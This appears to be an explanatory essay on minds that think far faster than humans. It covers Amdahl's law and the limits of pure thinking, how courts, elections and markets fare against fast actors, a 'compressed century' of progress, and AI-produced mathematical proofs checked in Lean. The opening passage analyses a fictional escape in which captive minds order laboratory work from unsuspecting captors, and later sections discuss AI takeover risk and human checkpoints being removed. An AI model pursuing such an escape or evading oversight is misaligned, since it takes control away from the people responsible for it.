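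Half a billion years in three days is a ratio of about 60 billion to one. At a million to one, the humans would get about 8,200 years in three days, and they would have nine hours with each frame from an ordinary webcam instead of ten years. That might still be enough, because the escape depends less on the ratio than on what the aliens provide. The aliens have already done the experiments and written them up, they connect their captives to a network, and their laboratories make whatever a stranger orders. The humans also need their first machines to work roughly as calculated. If the vials had failed, the humans would have had to arrange another attempt at the aliens' pace, giving somebody another chance to notice.

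The apple example has drawn the most detailed criticism. The computational physicist who blogs as titotal grants that the first few frames would teach an AI a lot, but questions how much frame 2,001 would add to the first 2,000. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other so weakly that a gentle breeze pushes them billions of times harder, so a webcam could not reveal that masses attract. Henry Cavendish needed heavy balls, a delicate balance and a draught-proof enclosure to measure the force. The post opens with pictures of an apple and some grass, and titotal later says that both are computer graphics made without any law of gravitation.

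Yudkowsky wrote only that general relativity would be one hypothesis under consideration. A mind with enough time could surely write down the equations, but it could also write down many rival theories that fit the apple's motion equally well, and it would need a measurement to choose between them.

### Thinkism and Amdahl's law

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, turned this into a general objection in *Thinkism* (2008). The title is his word for the belief that one can solve problems just by thinking about them cleverly enough. He was attacking a scenario similar to the ending of Yudkowsky's story. In that scenario, an AI solves protein folding within hours, emails orders to laboratories and receives the parts for a nanomachine two days later. Kelly asked what would happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared, and answered "not much." He argued that experiments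 on ageing take months or years because cell metabolism is slow and nobody can hurry it, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider.

Part of the scenario has since happened, and it partly supports each side. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold used computation to largely solve the problem of predicting a natural protein's shape, but it had learned from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had spent half a century measuring.

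Amdahl's law makes Kelly's objection exact. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, argued in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps only until the other parts take nearly all the time. Suppose that thinking takes up a share s of a research project at human speed, and the rest is waiting for cells to grow, equipment to arrive or patients to recover. If thinking becomes a million times faster, then

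speed-up of the whole project = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / 1,000,000)

If 90% of a ten-year project is thinking and the rest is waiting (s = 0.9), minds that think a million times faster complete it about 10 times faster, in one year, almost all of it spent waiting. Minds only a hundred times faster than ours would already speed it up 9.2 times, so most of the million-fold advantage is wasted. If 99% of the project is thinking (s = 0.99), it speeds up about 100 times and takes five weeks. To speed it up even half a million times, the original ten years could include only about five minutes of waiting.

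*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses the same law and gets the same factor of ten from a nearly opposite assumption. It assumes that AI speeds up the routine 90 percent of scientific work, including laboratory tests, while the remaining tenth, insight, stays slow because it has to come one step at a time. For a mind a million times faster, insight would be fast. The two results match because both assume that 90 percent of the work speeds up, and neither figure comes from a measurement.

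Where no experiment is needed, s is close to 1 and Kelly's objection has little force. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) gives a small example from mathematics, the search for the largest possible networks under certain limits. A computer can both propose such a network and check it. A public table gives the record for each of 126 cases, and its log lists 192 new records in 80 of those cases between January and early October 2026. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, doesn't claim that AI caused all of these records.

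Kelly was right that discoveries would not arrive overnight, but it doesn't follow that "you can relax". Even a tenfold speed-up of research could be a jump for the institutions that have to deal with the results. If an agency took five years to write rules for a new technology, research would advance in that time as far as it used to in fifty years.

### How much of the waiting could fast minds avoid?

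Amdahl's formula assumes that the division between thinking and waiting stays fixed, but fast minds would try to change that division. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) points out the same assumption of a fixed division in the formula's original use in computing.

They could start by choosing experiments better. Human researchers often run ten mediocre tests because nobody has a year to spend designing one excellent test. A team with centuries of thinking time could look for the single experiment that separates all the rival theories. If this cut the waiting to a tenth, a project with s = 0.9 would finish about 100 times sooner instead of ten times sooner. Some waits can't be shortened this way, such as the ten years it takes to learn directly whether an implant lasts ten years in a patient.

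Simulation can replace some experiments. DeBardeleben imagines a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations narrow these to 40. The laboratory picks six to make but has instrument time for only two. The simulations still depend on earlier measurements, and DeBardeleben notes that a model can't use a measurement no one has made.

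A fast mind would also find simulation very slow, because other people's computers wouldn't speed up with it. A processor that performs three billion steps a second would perform only three thousand per subjective second, about a thousandth of the speed of a home computer in the early 1980s. A program that takes half a minute to compile would take most of a subjective year. Waiting for people would be worse, since a colleague who took ten minutes to check something would keep the mind waiting for nineteen subjective years. Text is about the only thing the mind could produce quickly. At one book per subjective year, it would write some 2,700 books a day, but human readers would still need several hours for each.

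A mind that thinks a million times faster could work on thousands of projects at once while it waits for experiments to finish. No single project would finish sooner, but many more would finish each year. Laboratory space would then limit the number of projects. Automated equipment can already test 1,536 chemical compounds side by side on one plate, but a particle accelerator has a limited number of beam hours to divide among experiments.

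Gwern's essay *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* shows how much depends on this contact with the outside world. It considers a sealed room from the anime series *Dragon Ball Z*, in which two people live through a year while one day passes outside. Gwern finds surprisingly few uses for the room. Programmers could clear a year's backlog of bugs overnight, and a merchant could age cheese, but nobody inside can run a drug trial, order a missing part or ask an outside colleague whether the approach is wrong. The occupants also age a year. An emulated mind would escape most of these limits because it could send messages, use the world's power stations and factories, switch tasks while it waited, or slow itself down, and it would not age. Gwern suspects that people who dismiss fast minds as brains in a box are picturing the sealed room.

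### Courts, elections and markets on two clocks

Legal and political procedures happen in steps. In a lawsuit, for example, one side files, the other answers, and a judge rules. The deadlines are based on the assumption that everyone thinks at roughly the same speed. When one party has the equivalent of centuries to think between two steps, a procedure can still control that party's actions wherever they depend on something slow.

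Suppose a court orders a company run by fast minds to stop selling a product within the hour. The company has 114 subjective years to look for a way round the order. If the product leaves through a warehouse door, a bailiff can still enforce the order by standing there. An order freezing land or bank balances also works, as long as a registry or bank has to record each transfer. But court orders are nearly useless against anything the company can do on its own computers. The company could delete files while the judge was reading the first page of an application to preserve them, so someone else would need to have held copies from the start.

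The volume of argument would also be a problem. *The New Pro Se* (2026), which studies people who bring federal lawsuits without a lawyer, already warns of a "capacity mismatch" if AI lets them draft filings faster than courts can process them. In a 30-day public consultation, a company using minds a million times faster than ours would have the equivalent of 82,000 years to work on its response. It could write a separate, polished objection to every sentence of a proposed rule, and officials would have to read them all at human speed.

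In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask whether an uploaded mind sentenced to four years in prison should serve four calendar years or four subjective years. *Sentience and clock speed* reproduces the passage. For a mind running a million times faster than a human's, four calendar years would last four million subjective years, while four subjective years would pass in about two minutes. A fine avoids the problem because its amount doesn't depend on how fast the mind runs.

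In *Superintelligence and Law*, law professor Kolt (2026) distinguishes obeying the law out of fear of sanctions from obeying it because one accepts it as a standard for one's own conduct. The difference matters in practice for fast minds, because institutions can impose a sanction only at the next step of the procedure, while a mind that accepts the law would also follow it during the centuries it experiences in between. Kolt considers it an open question whether anyone can build AI that accepts law in this way. He also warns that if AI agents write the rules, new ones may appear so quickly that people can't know what the law is at a given time.

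An election would still settle who holds office if only ordinary people voted, once each, but the campaign would suffer more. A fast campaigner could prepare a different message for every voter, and an answer to anything an opponent might say, in the time the opponent took to read the morning's news. A ban on campaigning the day before the vote would keep some of its value, because it limits what reaches voters however fast the campaigner thinks. If the fast minds could vote too, each four-year term would keep them under the same government for four million subjective years.

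A stock exchange's closing time stops trading for everyone, but it doesn't remove the advantage of thinking faster. Between a close at 4 p.m. and an opening at 9:30 the next morning, a human trader has 17.5 hours to prepare, while a mind that thinks a million times faster would have the equivalent of about 2,000 years. The American exchange IEX already uses a much shorter pause, delaying incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second so that traders with the quickest connections can't act on price changes before the exchange has registered them. That delay would give the faster mind the equivalent of almost six minutes to think.

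These cases all depend on whether people can intervene before the outcome is fixed. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) makes having enough time a separate condition of human control, because people need time to use their authority to intervene and independent oversight. Automatic controls could help them gain that time. DeBardeleben wants controls outside an AI agent that can pause its work at machine speed and record what happened for a human reviewer. This suits a laboratory, where a pause usually does little harm, better than a market or a war. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns that if the controls are themselves AI agents, they face the same risks as the agents they watch.

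Competition also discourages any human checkpoint. Gwern observes that as the time a machine needs for its part of a joint task shrinks towards zero, the human part comes to take nearly all the time, so anyone in a hurry has a reason to remove the human. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests keeping democracy involved by giving citizens fast AI representatives, which would negotiate for them using a model of their values. It leaves open how these representatives would stay legitimate when they act too fast for humans to oversee in real time. At a million times human speed, a representative that consulted its voters once a month would act on its own for about 82,000 subjective years each time.

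## A century of progress in ten years

The effects of a tenfold speed-up are easier to picture using real history. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine that everything people discovered, invented and fought over between 1925 and 2025 had instead happened in the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, events happen ten times as fast, but people think no faster or better than they did.

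### The compressed century

In this version of history, aviators cross the Pacific nonstop in late 1925, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Thirty colonies become independent and write constitutions within a year. Chipmakers put a million times more transistors on a chip in four years, because the number doubles every ten weeks instead of every two years.

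The nuclear dates are the most alarming. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. Nuclear close calls happen more than once a year. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has about 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, has less than an hour to talk his captain, who wrongly believes war has begun, out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

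Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks." The record supports him, since most of the president's advisers leaned towards an air strike on the missile sites on the first day, and the president announced a naval blockade six and a half days later. At the tenfold pace, they would have had less than 16 hours to reach that decision.

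### Why an even speed-up would do no harm

If the president and his advisers had also thought and talked ten times faster, the 31 hours would have felt like 13 days, and they would probably have made the same decision. MacAskill said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that it is a philosophical question whether a completely uniform speed-up would mean anything.

The argument therefore depends on asymmetric acceleration, in which some processes, such as research, speed up while others, such as human deliberation, do not. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, the deadline depended on when the Soviet missiles would be ready to fire. Better technology could have brought that date forward and shortened the nearly twelve hours Washington needed to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev, but Kennedy's advisers would have needed just as long to change their minds.

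Speeding up technology has the same effect as slowing down everything else, so MacAskill and Moorhouse give a second version. Technology develops from 1925 to 2025 as it did, but people are awake for only 100 minutes a day, about a tenth of their normal waking hours. They get ten years' worth of waking time to understand a century of inventions and decide what to do about them.

The important difference between the two versions is generational turnover. In the sleepy century, people who have always known nuclear weapons eventually replace those who haven't. In the compressed decade, a general who is 50 at the start is only 60 at the end, and an officer trained on cavalry has to command drones. Stefan Torges described this kind of limit in the subtitle of a November 2026 essay for Forethought, a research centre where MacAskill also works: "AI can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming."

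### Which institutions fail first

Many institutions work in rounds, such as a term of office or a lawsuit with its appeals. Dividing ten years by the length of a round shows how many chances an institution would get to respond during the compressed decade:

| Institution | One full round | Change during it at the tenfold pace | Full rounds in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential term | 4 years | 40 years' worth | 2 |
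| Major lawsuit with appeals (*United States v. Microsoft*) | 6 years | 60 years' worth | 1 |
| Major treaty (Law of the Sea Convention) | 21 years | 210 years' worth | 0 |
| Working life | 40 years | 400 years' worth | 0 |

Institutions would first lose the ability to learn from failures that take decades to appear. Asbestos typically causes the cancer mesothelioma 20 to 50 years after exposure. If chemists invented a similar material at the start of the compressed decade, builders could install a century's worth of it before the first patient fell ill. Even lessons learned quickly would come late. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. At the tenfold pace, those eight months would contain almost seven years of events, which is enough time for another close call.

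Treaties would be the next to fail, because they often take too long to negotiate and bring into force. Governments began negotiating the Law of the Sea Convention in 1973 and signed it in 1982, but it did not come into force until 1994. If they had started on the first day of the compressed decade, the convention would still not have been in force on the last. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes the same mismatch today between negotiations that take years and AI systems that change monthly or even weekly. Some treaties are much faster. American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the text of the Partial Test Ban Treaty in under two weeks in July 1963, and it came into force that October. But governments had been discussing a test ban since the 1950s, and the Cuban missile crisis had recently frightened them.

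Courts can keep up somewhat longer because they can act before a case is over. The US government sued Microsoft in 1998, partly over its treatment of the rival browser company Netscape, and the last appeal over the settlement ended in 2004. By then Netscape's owner had disbanded it. Yet a judge may need only days to order a company to stop doing something, and the Supreme Court decided *Bush v. Gore* five weeks after the 2000 election. Courts can hurry a few cases, but if every case were urgent, most would have to wait.

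Elections would stop working as a check on particular decisions. If American elections kept their current schedule in the compressed century, there would be two presidential elections instead of 25. Calvin Coolidge, who won in 1924, would deal with the Wall Street crash, the Second World War and the Cuban missile crisis before voters chose his successor. The successor's single term would run from the Vietnam War to the early years of Facebook. Parliamentary systems would do better, since a British prime minister can call an election and hold it about six weeks later.

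Short deadlines also cause trouble, but people can change them, unlike the time asbestos takes to cause cancer. A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites the US Food and Drug Administration, which must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead. In 2020, its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. Congress could shorten the required notice with one sentence of legislation.

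Legislation already has this problem at today's pace of progress. Some AI rules are stricter for models trained with more computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that such rules may work less well now that developers can also improve a model's results by using more computation while it answers. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed experts on the future of European AI policy, and most expected AI to outstrip governments' capacity to regulate it within a decade.

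### Medieval people on the verge of general AI

The people of 1925 already had universities, central banks and mass elections. In *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, Brian Tomasik starts earlier, imagining that people in the Middle Ages had developed technology so quickly that they were about to build general AI. Tomasik thinks they would have improved their beliefs and institutions along the way but still made worse decisions than we can, because they would have missed centuries of philosophy, political reform and changing social norms. MacAskill described a similar case to 80,000 Hours, in which a king has to replace his bows and arrows with atomic weapons just after learning that his god doesn't exist and that he descends from monkeys.

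Tomasik grants that richer societies tend to be more reflective. He asks a narrower question, which is whether a given increase in wealth and technology brings more wisdom when it comes slowly or when it comes fast. He suspects that slow is better, and compares societies to crystals, which have fewer defects when they grow slowly. We can put the idea in a simple formula:

wisdom gained per unit of technology = b + a / s

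Here s is the speed of progress relative to normal, b is the wisdom that comes with the technology itself, for example through cheap books or better data, and a is the part that comes only with time. If a and b are equal at normal speed, a tenfold speed-up leaves 0.5 + 0.05, or 55 percent of the usual wisdom for each step. Nobody has measured a or b, but if a is above zero and b stays the same, wisdom per step falls as progress speeds up.

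The best counterarguments deny that b stays the same. Faster growth may bring more trade sooner, which could prevent wars. Tomasik reports the investor Peter Thiel's view that people cooperate more easily in a growing economy, where everyone can gain, than in a stagnant one, where one person's gain is another's loss. He also quotes Carl Shulman, who notes that rising incomes go together with stable democracy and peace.

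Waiting is also risky because conditions are fairly good now and could get worse, perhaps through another Cold War. Such a conflict might slow the economy but speed up military research, so slower growth could even bring AI sooner. Tomasik also warns against slowing down only the cautious, because that would leave the reckless ahead.

MacAskill concludes that the overall effect of faster growth is unclear, and the historical evidence doesn't settle it. West Germany and Japan grew very quickly after 1945 while they built stable democracies, which supports the optimists. But those countries were mostly catching up with technology and institutions that already existed elsewhere. He thinks growth of about 10 percent a year would be a good pace, partly because China has already lived through it. Nobody has experienced the much higher rates that a compressed century might bring.

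### Why the thought experiment might come true

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably cause a century of technological progress in less than ten years, unless governments and companies agree to slow it down. They note that AI companies were increasing the computing power available to run models by about 2.5 times a year, while the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together these trends allow about 25 times as many AI workers each year, so AI research effort would double every eleven weeks. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year and would take 18 years to double.

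At these rates AI would seem unimportant until shortly before it dominated research. If AI contributed 1 percent as much research effort as humans this year, it would contribute 25 percent as much next year, six times as much the year after, and about 156 times as much the year after that.

The tenfold fall in cost is the less certain of the two inputs. MacAskill and Moorhouse base it partly on the price of matching GPT-3.5, which fell from $20 to about $0.04 per million tokens (pieces of text) in less than three years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates of the fall, from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the task and the level of performance. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the research group's findings, reported in November 2026 that spending on computing was still rising, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

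Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because the easiest discoveries come first and researchers duplicate one another's work. Using a standard growth model, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to rise at least 600-fold over that time, or roughly double every year. In their conservative scenario, effort rises fivefold a year once AI matches human researchers, which produces more than three centuries of progress in the decade.

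None of this requires AI to speed up its own improvement, though the two authors thought there was a roughly even chance that it would. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this effect is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but has been getting stronger.

### Physical bottlenecks, slow adoption and AI advisers

Kevin Kelly's objection that experiments are slow applies here too. MacAskill's example is an ideal trial of how early diet affects life expectancy, which would take 70 years. To allow for such delays, he and Moorhouse raise the required growth in AI research effort from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, still far below the ten-million-fold growth they conservatively project. But they concede that the result depends on the model. If extra researchers eventually could do almost nothing useful except wait for experiments,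 a ten-million-fold increase might speed up progress only about thirteenfold, and less once ideas became harder to find. They say a century of progress in a decade would then no longer be clearly the right forecast.

They also reply that progress is an average, so a burst of mathematics and computer science could make up for slow medicine. That makes a century's worth of progress easier to reach, but less like the century they describe. Ten years of new weapons in one year would strain treaties far more than a hundred years of pure mathematics in a decade. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that the physical parts of research will have advanced less than the digital parts by 2030, but that there will be strong incentives to speed up the physical parts.

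Another objection is that inventions change little until people use them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, expect its adoption to take decades. Slow adoption would give institutions time to deal with anything that needs millions of users, such as AI doctors. It would give them much less protection against inventions that one government can use alone. For example, the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three weeks after first testing one.

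Slow adoption could also hurt the institutions that have to respond. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) argues that the US government is falling behind private companies in using AI, which could leave it unable to respond to threats that AI creates. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that adoption had sped up but remained concentrated in a few large agencies. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The AI Adoption Gap* doubts that outsiders could have tools ready for the government to use in a crisis, because officials would still need to approve them, buy them and train staff.

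The most hopeful reply is that AI advisers would speed up institutions as well. They could draft laws, forecast the effects of policies and find terms that both sides of a negotiation might accept. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that rapid progress could push politicians into reform, but could equally push them into hasty and unenforceable bans.

Advisers would help most where institutions are slow because analysis is slow, and less where delay serves a purpose, such as giving a defendant time to prepare a case, or where people have to agree. On 80,000 Hours, the interviewer Rob Wiblin asked whether Congress could meet around the clock. If a chamber now sits for eight hours on 150 days a year, sitting all day, every day would give it about seven times as many hours of debate. But each member would still need to sleep, and would understand the world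 no better than before. MacAskill doubted that such measures would be nearly enough, and Wiblin pointed out that even agreeing to them would take too long.

### What people would have to decide beforehand

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenges" for developments whose handling could greatly affect the value of present and future life. These include the danger of AI systems taking control, new weapons, seizures of power by small groups, and technologies that let a regime make its values permanent. Governments would also have to decide what rights digital minds should have and who owns resources in space, while competition rewarded whoever took the most risks and AI-written persuasion made public debate harder. The list also includes sharing out enormous wealth and problems nobody has thought of yet.

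The two authors accept that some problems can wait until superintelligence has been made safe and can solve them. Searching for new drugs by hand today, for instance, will matter little if AI soon does it far better. But problems that arrive before superintelligence can't be left for it to solve. If a group used weaker AI to take over a country, it would also control the later, stronger AI, so nobody else could use that AI to undo the coup.

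Other opportunities disappear once people know who is winning. While the race between the United States and China is still open, each might prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's future resources to a 20 percent chance of getting everything, so both have a reason to promise to share. After the race, the winner would no longer have that reason. Similarly, limits on how much power one person or company can hold are easiest to pass before anyone knows whom they would restrain. This is a good argument for making the promises early, but it doesn't show that the winner would keep them. The paper acknowledges that making such commitments credible would be very hard, and suggests that AI could help enforce them.

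There is limited time to shape space law, because MacAskill and Moorhouse expect governments to make major new agreements by around 2027, and the last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. They would like a new treaty to require broad international consent for missions beyond the solar system, since whoever settles other stars first might keep them indefinitely. Such a clause may be easy to add while hardly anyone cares about it.

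Developers would have to decide in advance what an AI adviser should do if a president gave it an order that seemed to violate the constitution. Civil servants would need permission to use the best models, and training in how to use them, before a crisis began. Voters and company boards would have to choose responsible leaders early, since replacing a leader can take months or years. AI researchers could refuse to work for reckless companies, but they would lose that influence once AI could do their jobs.

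Finally, people would need to recognise when the fast period had begun, which could be difficult if each advance looked modest. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a trigger in advance, such as the point at which AI has automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers. Much of the evidence needed to measure that is inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how their researchers spend their time and how often they use AI for high-stakes decisions, and that governments set up confidential ways to report some of these figures.

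## Research when the best results come from far more capable minds

In the compressed century, people still make every discovery, but at ten times the usual pace. In *The Evolution of Human Science*, a one-page story by the American writer Ted Chiang (2000) published in *Nature*, people have stopped making discoveries. The story is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that last received a report of original research 25 years earlier. Gene therapy on embryos has produced "metahumans", who far surpass ordinary scientists and share their findings through digital neural transfer, which ordinary brains can't use.

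Journals now print second-hand translations of metahuman findings, and even the most brilliant human readers find them puzzling. Some scientists have quit because they will probably never again be the first to discover anything. The rest interpret metahuman work. They decipher old papers, take devices apart to learn the physics behind them, and study a collider under the Gobi Desert from a distance, using a neutrino detector that they don't understand either. Scientists get credit for decoding results, as with "the Humphries decipherment" of ten-year-old genetics papers. A child can train as a metahuman scientist only by growing up with neural transfer therapy. Almost no parents still choose it, because the child becomes incomprehensible to them.

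The editor thinks the interpreters should continue their work, partly because they may notice uses that metahumans overlook. Critics compare the interpreters to Native Americans researching how to smelt bronze when European steel tools were already available. The editor replies that humans live in an age of abundance and aren't competing with metahumans.

Mathematicians have begun to find out how much of this is realistic.

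### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

The mathematician Bloom runs a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, many of them obscure. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 of the problems changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, though people had solved some of them years earlier. Famous problems were solved much more slowly until the middle of 2026.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and checked how many of the top 100 mathematicians or AI systems had resolved. They had resolved 32 in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a whole year was four, so the new rate is 16 times the old record. The best-known case is the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are spread out. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic,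 proved it in November with unreleased versions of the company's Claude model.

Ranking problems by mentions favours old problems with familiar names, which are also the ones an AI company would pick to impress people. A much-mentioned problem also need not be important. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance instead, using language models to compare them in pairs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's largest release of results, on 6 October, included apparent proofs for 90 of those 500. The two rankings therefore support the same conclusion, although ProofAtlas counts scholarly fame towards importance, so its ranking isn't fully independent of mentions.

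A count of solved problems also leaves out the failures. The October release covered 372 problems, but Leech and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had tried about 4,000, so more than nine in ten attempts produced nothing worth releasing. OpenAI classed 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. The successes were cheap, each costing very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing.

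Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, single cases that refute a general claim, which suggests that AI can do well on problems where it can't just search for one. djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results on the 300 most-mentioned problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

### From a machine's proof to human understanding

In 2009, the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about what quantum computers can do. A quantum computer can factor large numbers far faster than an ordinary computer using any known method, because the problem contains a repeating pattern. Aaronson and Ambainis wanted to know whether quantum computers could have a similar advantage on random data, which almost never contains a pattern to exploit. They showed that if a certain statement about polynomials is true, quantum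 computers have no such advantage for yes-or-no questions.

Suppose a quantum computer looks at its input T times before answering. Its chance of answering yes is then a polynomial in the bits of the input, with degree at most 2T. The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives a small example:

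f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x₃ is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f only when x₂ is 1, and flipping x₂ changes f only when x₁ is 1, so each has an influence of 0.02. An ordinary computer that reads only x₄ removes 86 percent of the variance in f.

The conjecture is that whenever such a polynomial varies noticeably, at least one bit has a noticeable influence, however many bits there are. If so, an ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, then the most influential bit in the polynomial that remains, and continue until the answer hardly varies. It needs to read more bits than the quantum computer does, but not exponentially more.

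The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof on 6 November 2026. David Turturean and Jim Halverson led the work, which used PSI's own research system and an unreleased Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day of its run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formally written proof, accepted it, and the system later improved the result twice.

Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, who had proved a special case in August, then read the full proof and wrote a more readable account. It was already available when Aaronson (2026) discussed the news on 8 November in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*. He had not yet understood the proof himself, but he believed it because Lean had accepted it and these experts had understood it.

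Chiang predicted this kind of interpretation, but here it took weeks, while the scientists in his story were still puzzling over ten-year-old papers. The proof was also less alien than metahuman science because it extends ideas that several mathematicians had already published.

Some AI proofs are much harder to read. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, it is infeasibly hard to find even slightly better approximate answers than a standard method gives. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards a proof for much of her career. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), written by her husband, quotes her first impressions. She thought the proof read as if its author were on psychedelics, and found it impossible to follow without AI help. So she asked OpenAI's model Astra to state the main claims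 clearly, and it assembled them from all over the text.

Chiang's scientists work from cryptic translations and have no metahuman to question, whereas a mathematician can ask an AI model to explain a step in another way. The model's explanation may be wrong, but if there is a formal proof, the mathematician can at least be confident that the theorem is true.

### Checking that keeps pace with discovery

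In peer review, a referee usually has to understand a proof to check it. The proof-checking program Lean can confirm that each step follows without any insight into the argument, and a university that wants more checking can buy computers much faster than it can train referees.

Until recently, people had to translate a proof into Lean by hand, which could take years. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how that changed. In May 2026, Meta's automatic translation of 26 textbooks was found to be full of errors. In early September, Anthropic's AI agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts accepted the result. By 9 November, Anthropic could do it in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math has since formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages that no one person had fully understood. Axiom found 96 errors,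 all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers.

Alpöge's announcement of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how little checking a proof now depends on reading it. The announcement was four pages long, and Pagel (2026) reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that the formal proof published with it had 17 million lines. Reading that proof at one line a second, without sleeping, would take a person more than six months.

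People still have to check that each statement in Lean matches the problem they care about. This can be a small job. OpenAI's 199-page proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis has a formal statement of only nine lines, which uses a standard definition from Lean's library. But four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed the match for its results. Only 42 percent of those results had complete Lean proofs. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

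The website Left to Solve invites anyone to set an AI agent to work on one of 57,410 open problems, and a program's check determines whether a proof counts. Only 1,939 of the problems already have a statement in Lean, so a person or an AI has to write an exact statement for the rest first.

### Full queues at the archive

Chiang's journal has gone 25 years without a submission, while real publishers receive too many. The server arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals review them, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. In that last month, it also received almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Many of the extra papers had little substance. 闻乐 (2026), reporting for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, relays arXiv's complaint about "salami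 papers", in which researchers split one study into several papers.

On 1 October, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month as a stopgap. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so members of large teams can take turns submitting. Submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, according to *Times Higher Education*. About 21,000 people submitting twice each could reach that total without exceeding the limit.

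Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap makes the amount of science entering the record depend on how much time volunteer moderators have rather than on how much science people are doing. That is fair, but a server that accepted everything would only shift the sorting to readers. Automatic proof checking can relieve the moderators of some mathematics papers, but it can't establish whether a biology paper's measurements are sound or whether a correct theorem is worth reading.

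For the most important results, Chiang's prediction about journals is closer to the truth. OpenAI posted its October papers on a public code-sharing site, and Alpöge used a personal website. An advisory group that included Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten had recommended OpenAI's release. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Henry Wilton complains that OpenAI makes it impossible for mathematicians to digest the results by not submitting papers to journals. That seems too strong, given how quickly experts digested PSI's proof without a journal. But the October release had 372 results, whereas PSI's proof was a single result in a field with a team ready to explain it.

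Prize committees have kept a slower timetable. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for the Riemann hypothesis, and its long-standing rules require publication in a recognised outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Alpöge published the computer-checked proof on the day of the announcement, but waiting two more years does little harm when only a prize depends on it.

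### Credit, training and motivation

The October papers name no authors, which Wilton says implies that mathematics is no longer a human endeavour. Other announcements spread credit widely. Aaronson congratulated PSI's two leaders, their company and Claude, but said he didn't know how much the company's system had added to what Claude could do alone. Earlier researchers contributed too. Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that a favourite technique of his, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another, appears in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems.

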